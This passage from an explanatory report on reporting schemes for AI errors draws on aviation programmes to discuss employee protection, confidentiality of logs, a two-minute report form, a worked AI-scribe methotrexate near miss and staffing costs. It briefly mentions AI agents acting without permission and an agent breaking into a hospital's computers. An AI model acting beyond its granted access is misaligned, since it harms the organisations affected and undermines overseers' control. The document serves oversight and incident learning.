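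Narrower protection for companies that report could avoid this. A regulator could reduce its own penalties in return for a prompt and complete report, without limiting injured people's claims. The receiver could keep the report confidential but publish the date on which the maker learned of the fault. The maker would lose the reduction if it did not repair the product or warn its customers within a fixed time. Companies would disclose less under these terms than under full immunity, but preserving the patient's claim justifies that loss.

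### Protecting only the employee

Much of this dispute concerns companies that build AI, but in AI-assisted work the person who notices an error usually works for a customer of those companies. The doctor in the warfarin example works for a clinic that bought the AI scribe. A scheme could protect the doctor, withhold the clinic's name and identify the product without offering its maker any immunity.

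The doctor does not need the maker's permission to report, just as a pilot does not need Boeing's. The clinic has some reason to welcome the report because it wants a scribe that works, though it may worry about revealing that its doctors sign drafts unread. The maker would object that one doctor's account could be mistaken, which is a fair objection, since ASRS does not verify reports either. Accascina seems right to suggest that the organisation concerned should be able to correct errors and point out real dangers in publishing, but should not decide alone whether to publish.

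The harder problem is who can promise the doctor protection from punishment. The FAA could offer to waive pilots' penalties because it was the body that would have imposed them. No single body punishes everyone who uses AI at work. Medical boards discipline doctors, courts and bar associations discipline lawyers, and employers can dismiss either. A hub at NIST could keep the doctor's name secret, but it could not waive a medical board's penalty. Congress could forbid employers to retaliate against people who report, as Croxton and colleagues recommend, which would address the most common fear.

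Employee protection would be less effective inside the AI companies. Few people there may know about a given incident, so managers could guess who reported it. The evidence is in logs that an employee may have no right to copy. Croxton and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking out, so a law would have to override such contracts as well as ban retaliation. Even then, an engineer who reveals a hidden breach is a whistleblower and takes a much larger risk than the doctor. Robusto would have the same hub receive both kinds of report. That could deter clinics, since few employers will encourage their staff to use a channel known for accusations.

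### One collector or several?

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and rail, to see what might suit AI. They sorted the systems along seven dimensions:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights
- whether they cover hazards, near misses or harm
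- whether reporting is voluntary
- who knows the reporter's name
- what happens afterwards

They found that non-regulators generally run the reporting systems meant for learning, which supports having NIST or a similar body collect the reports rather than an AI regulator. They also point out that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad.

But Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model will transfer to AI. The railway version had attracted only 23 of about 800 companies by 2022. AI developers compete fiercely, guard technical details, and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. Harm from general-purpose AI can also arise in any industry. The objections about secrecy and unions are strong for a scheme like SAFE, which needs developers to take part. They are weaker when the reporters are nurses or pilots, who often have unions and have no trade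 secrets to guard.

The last objection is a reason to have several collectors. An analyst who phones the doctor about a drug list should know medicine, and one who phones a lawyer about a citation should know law. Doctors are also more likely to have heard of ECRI, which already takes reports of AI errors, than of a new hub. Aviation reporting is also divided, with the FAA running at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

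The collectors in each field could then send de-identified reports to a shared register in a common format that lists the product, date, task and kind of error. The register's analysts would look for the same fault across fields, and could ask makers which underlying model each product used. Wei and Heim mention a similar "federated" arrangement. The register would probably cost less than the full hub, which Croxton and colleagues price at $10 million to $25 million a year, or three to eight times what NASA pays its contractor to process aviation reports. It would fail if each field described errors in its own way, because nobody could match a lawyer's report with a doctor's.

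Such a channel would supplement the laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, and could collect the many incidents they don't cover. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports under the EU's code go to the authorities and not to the public, and misbehaviour that causes no security breach or measurable harm fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

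GovAI would extend the legal duty to report to cover near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that an overly broad duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would bear the duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. A duty makes sense for a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers, because the logs can later prove that the developer failed to report it. It would achieve little in the doctor's case, because the correction left no record that could reveal a failure to report.

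## How would an organisation set up its own scheme?

Unlike a national register, an employer can promise not to discipline its own staff over what they report. Airlines make that promise in their ASAPs, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a circular on running one, is a detailed model. The invented clinics with 100,000 AI-drafted notes and 80 reports a year could borrow much of it. They should make the decisions below before they start. The FAA's *Lessons Learned Best Practices* advises airlines not to launch until every party has committed to the terms. Under the circular, staff get written details at least two weeks beforehand.

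### Which events to ask for

The clinics should ask for a short list of events instead of all 1,600 catches:

- a wrong drug, dose or allergy in a draft
- any error that someone noticed after the doctor had signed
- a note in the wrong patient's record
- a tool that acted without permission
- a new kind of error, or a sudden rise in a familiar one

Errors that get past the first check may be common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 Kenyan clinics where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation.

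Staff can flag everything else with a button. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) suggests a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each output. It also describes how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, keeps a separate list of AI complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day.

The clinics also need a rule for which near misses to send to an outside database. In British Columbia, pharmacies have had to set their own criteria since June 2026. According to the College of Pharmacists of BC's *Near Miss Management*, the criteria must cover events that would probably have caused harm if they had reached the patient.

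### Who receives the reports

For most organisations, the best person to receive reports is a safety lead who does not manage the people reporting, with an outside route for complaints about the safety lead or senior managers. A line manager knows the work and can often fix a problem the same day, but also writes the reporter's appraisal and may have set the workload that caused the error. An outside body protects names best but cannot change a clinic's templates or rota. A practice with four doctors has nobody independent enough to be safety lead but could share one with neighbouring practices, much as small airlines pay an outside facilitator to run their ASAPs.

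Staff should report near misses on the incident form they already use, with an added question asking whether AI was involved. Duke Health does this with a flag in its ordinary safety reporting system. The answers should include "don't know", because a pharmacist who sees a strange drug list may not know whether AI produced it, and so would never open a form labelled "AI errors". *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, also recommends using existing systems, and adds that someone should be named as responsible for AI safety.

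### What to promise, and what to exclude

The promise could be short:

> We will not use your report, or anything we find because you sent it, to start or support disciplinary action. This promise does not cover deliberate harm, being under the influence of alcohol or drugs at work, or lying in the report. We may ask you to do extra training, but we will not record the training in your personnel file.

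The clinics should explain the sentence about training when they launch the scheme. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that, according to the pilots' union, many pilots saw any extra training or flight test after a report as punishment.

Copying the FAA's exclusions word for word would be a mistake. An airline may use a report to discipline someone if the report involves crime, alcohol, drugs or "intentional falsification", which the FAA defines as a knowingly false statement about a material fact. Many AI tools ask users to tick a box confirming that they checked the output. A doctor who ticks it without reading the output has arguably made such a statement. The FAA's wording could therefore remove protection from the events the clinics most need to hear about.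 The promise above excludes only lies in the report itself.

The FAA also excludes reckless and intentional violations, but a pilot who reports one loses only the protection from FAA action. The airline still may not use the written report for discipline. The clinics could adopt that distinction and leave culpability to a separate process that relies on other evidence. They should also give examples of what they exclude, because members of the airlines' review committees told the FAA in surveys that they struggled to interpret an earlier exclusion, "intentional disregard for safety".

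### Self-reported use of unapproved tools

An accountant who pastes tax records into a banned chatbot knows that the firm prohibits it, so the FAA's definition of intentional conduct would exclude his report. If an employer follows that rule, it will receive few reports about the tools it knows least about. However, the ban will have no force if the employer forgives every self-report indefinitely.

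A time-limited amnesty would avoid both problems. For the first 60 days, anyone could declare an unapproved tool without being punished for past use, provided they stopped using it or applied for approval. The employer would use the answers to complete its list of AI tools, which Joyce and colleagues consider essential. If half the staff declare the same chatbot, the employer should approve it or supply a similar one.

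After the 60 days, the employer would still not use a report against the person who made it, but it could act on the conduct if a client complained independently. Someone who continued the conduct after a warning would also lose the protection for their report.

Colleagues who obeyed the ban may resent the amnesty. That is a real drawback, but the amnesty covers only past use, and the people it protects have to give up the tool. The employer must also be honest about what it cannot keep secret. If client records have leaked, it can still protect the accountant's job, but it may have to tell the client or a data regulator.

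### Who sorts the reports

In an ASAP, a committee with one member each from management, the employees' group and the FAA decides which reports to accept and what to fix. The members must reach a consensus, meaning a decision that each can accept even if nobody thinks it is the best one. The clinics' committee could consist of the safety lead, a clinician elected by the staff, and someone who understands the tool. The safety lead would remove names before the other two see a report, which the FAA's circular also allows airlines to do.

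The person who introduced the tool should answer questions but not decide whether it failed. Joyce and colleagues recommend keeping the team that deploys a tool separate from the team that oversees it. The 2009 audit shows the risk when reviewers aren't independent. An FAA inspector on one airline's committee had previously flown for that airline, and he passed it confidential information about a complaint against the committee's decision.

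### When people hear back

The reporter should get a receipt at once, a personal reply within five working days, and a final message about what changed or why nothing did. Airlines may reject their committee's recommendations, but the FAA expects the ASAP manager to record the reason. If the clinics did the same, they would have an honest explanation to give the reporter.

If the error could seriously hurt someone, the safety lead should warn other users the same day, without waiting for the vendor to confirm the fault. The vendor should get a de-identified example that day too. For lesser faults, a monthly summary is enough. Before buying the tool, the clinics should write a named contact, a deadline for replies and notice of version changes into the vendor's contract, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards. They also need a plan for working without the tool if they have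 to switch it off.

### A two-minute form

The table shows a form for the invented event described further below. The times are estimates and add up to 100 seconds.

| Field | Who or what supplies it | Reporter's time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reporter, from a list | 5 seconds | AI scribe |
| Version, date and time | System log | – | Updated last Thursday |
| Task | Reporter, from a list | 5 seconds | Drafting a consultation note |
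| Input | System log | – | Recording of the consultation |
| Output | Reporter gives the wrong words and the right ones; log supplies the full draft | 45 seconds | "Methotrexate 10 mg daily"; should be weekly |
| What the user did | Reporter; log supplies any edits | 10 seconds | Signed the note |
| How someone noticed | Reporter | 15 seconds | A nurse queried the prescription |
| What could have followed | Reporter | 15 seconds | A fatal overdose |
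| Has it happened before? | Reporter | 5 seconds | Not that I know of |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a longer list of details, including the tool's intended use, the group of patients affected, the corrective action and, where possible, the number of times people used the tool. A doctor could not supply most of these between patients, so the safety team can add them later.

The form records the AI tool's version, or at least the date, because the tool may have been updated since. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates. Submitting the form should also save a copy of the log automatically, since the vendor may delete the original within days.

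### Logs and confidentiality

The log that records what the AI scribe did also includes the doctor's name and how long the draft was open before she signed it. Removing her name from the report does little to keep her anonymous if a manager can look up the note and find her name there.

Airlines faced the same problem with flight recorders. Many routinely analyse the data from ordinary flights, and the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how they protect the crews. The airline removes the crew's identity when it first processes the data. A *gatekeeper*, usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can link the data back to the crew for a limited time, and nobody may question the crew without the gatekeeper's agreement. An airline might count every flight that banks beyond 45 degrees but consider contacting the crew only at 60 degrees.

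Separate custody of this kind would suit the clinics. An elected clinician could hold the key that links logs to names and release only the draft, the recording and the version. But the vendor and the clinics' own IT staff can usually read the logs too, so the clinics would have to restrict and record their access.

The clinics could also delete the doctor's name from the scheme's files a set time after closing a case, such as 30 days. Under *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), an airline keeps the full data until it has finished its review and then a reduced set for studying trends. But the clinics cannot delete the doctor's name from the patient's record, which has to show who signed the note. Deletion would therefore hide that the doctor filed the report, but the patient's record would still link the doctor to the error.

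A rule against disciplinary use works even when everyone can guess who reported, but it depends on managers keeping their word. It also has a loophole. The FAA lets an airline discipline a pilot using information the airline obtained independently of the report. Such evidence may be scarce in a cockpit, but an AI tool logs almost everything, so a manager who has heard about a report could search the log and claim to have found the evidence independently. The clinics should ban managers from searching logs because of a report, and require them to record the reason and date of every search that names an employee.

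Clinics that can adopt only one of these protections should choose the disciplinary rule, because it deals directly with what staff fear. Separate custody is the best addition, since it makes the rule harder to break. Any exceptions should be in writing. The CAA expects managers and crew representatives to sign a document stating when the airline may withdraw confidentiality, such as for gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern". The second phrase is vague and needs examples.

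None of this binds a court. AVweb's *FOQA*, an article about flight-data programmes, identifies three threats to confidentiality: FAA enforcement, public-records requests and lawsuits. US rules address the first two. The US Department of Transportation has barred the FAA from using the data for enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts, and an FAA order (2003) protects the data airlines submit to the agency from public disclosure. Neither rule prevents a passenger's lawyer from demanding the data from the airline.

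American courts have disagreed about whether airline employees' reports are privileged. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave ASAP material a qualified privilege in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia, but in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one in a case about a crash at Lexington. The clinics should assume that a patient who sues can obtain the medical record, the scribe's logs and the managers' emails. The patient may also be able to obtain the report, unless a legal privilege like a Patient Safety Organization's protects it. The clinics should set deletion dates in advance and suspend deletion when a claim looks likely, because they cannot delete evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

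### One report, from filing to fix

A patient tells his doctor that he takes 10 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The AI scribe writes "daily", a dose that could kill him. The doctor skims the draft, ticks the box to say she has checked it, and signs. Later that day, a nurse preparing the repeat prescription notices the dose and phones her. The doctor corrects the note and fills in the near-miss form, admitting that she had not read the drug list.

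The safety lead sees "fatal overdose" and calls her within the hour. The gatekeeper retrieves the recording, in which the patient clearly says "once a week", and finds that the vendor updated the scribe the previous Thursday. The gatekeeper withholds the signing time because nobody needs it to find the fault.

The safety lead then searches all notes since Thursday for drugs that people take weekly. The search finds nine notes, and the scribe had written "daily" in three of them, including the one reported. Another doctor had corrected the second but told nobody. The third is still wrong, so the clinic phones the patient, who has fortunately been following the label on his old box. By five o'clock the clinic has warned every doctor to check weekly drugs and sent the vendor a de-identified example.

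On Tuesday the safety lead tells the doctor about the other two notes. On Thursday the vendor confirms that the update changed how the scribe shortens instructions, and it then restores the old version. The clinics run 20 scripted consultations about weekly drugs, and all 20 drafts are correct. If the scribe still made the error a third of the time, the chance of 20 correct drafts would be well under one in a thousand.

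The committee also recommends that the prescribing software block prescriptions of daily methotrexate for arthritis, which would also prevent a tired human from making the same mistake. The clinics agree. Nobody disciplines the doctor, but the committee asks how many other doctors skim the drug list and checks whether appointments leave time to read it. She receives a final message, and the monthly summary describes the event without naming her or her clinic.

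The case should be reviewed again after it is closed. The FAA asks ASAP committees to check each year that fixes have worked and that later changes, such as a revised manual, have not undone them. The clinics should repeat the 20 consultations after every update to the AI tool.

### Staff time for 80 reports

The estimate below assumes that half the reports need a phone call and a look at the logs, and that one in ten needs a full investigation.

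| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the form | 80 reports, 2 minutes each | 3 |
| Reading, sorting and replying | 80 reports, 20 minutes each | 27 |
| Follow-up calls | 40 calls, 15 minutes, two people | 20 |
| Retrieving logs and removing names | 40 reports, 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Committee meetings | 12 meetings, 1 hour, three people | 36 |
| Full investigations | 8 investigations, 10 hours each | 80 |
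| Warnings to users and the vendor | 12 warnings, 2 hours each | 24 |
| Checking that fixes worked | 8 fixes, 4 hours each | 32 |
| Annual review | One review | 20 |
| **Total** | | **262** |

This is about seven weeks of one person's time, or a little over three hours per report. Setting up the scheme and training staff would add to this. The people who report account for only about 1% of the hours, so a shorter form would save the clinics almost no time, though it might bring in more reports.

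The total depends mostly on how many reports the clinics investigate. If 20 needed a full investigation and a check of the fix, the scheme would take about 430 hours. Reading and answering all 1,600 catches would take 533 hours before any investigation, which is the practical reason to keep the list of reportable events short. A manager who can spare only 50 hours should ask for reports of one kind of error at a time, since collecting 80 reports and ignoring most of them would teach staff not to bother reporting.

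### Signs that the scheme is failing

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so each needs a check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Only one profession reports | The others do not use the tool | Compare reports with each group's use of the tool, then ask five people in a silent group about the last error they caught |
| Nobody can trace a change to a report | The reports described known faults | Pick ten closed reports and look for a dated change, or a recorded reason for refusing one |
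| Reports fall | The tool has improved | Count reports per 1,000 outputs, then measure errors directly with planted errors and a sample of drafts |
| Someone faces discipline after reporting | The employer had independent evidence | Have the gatekeeper compare disciplinary cases with reporters' names, and check whether anyone searched the logs after the report |

The check on changes should also cover whether the same problems keep being reported. In the 2009 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found airlines reporting the same problems, such as missed altitudes and misused checklists, quarter after quarter, with the same proposed remedies. A list of completed actions would have made those schemes look active even though the problems kept recurring.

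A scheme can also fail if the people running it forgive too much. The audit began after an airline's committee accepted a report from two pilots about an accident in El Paso that killed a mechanic. The auditors argued that accidents did not belong in the scheme, because investigators would examine them anyway. The clinics should likewise send any event that injures a patient to their ordinary investigation process, while keeping their promise about the report itself.

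An organisation needs to respond most quickly when someone is disciplined after making a report, because one case can end the scheme. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways stopped their ASAPs in disputes over how the airlines had treated people who reported. Delta's pilots stopped theirs for similar reasons in December 2006 and did not restart it until January 2009.
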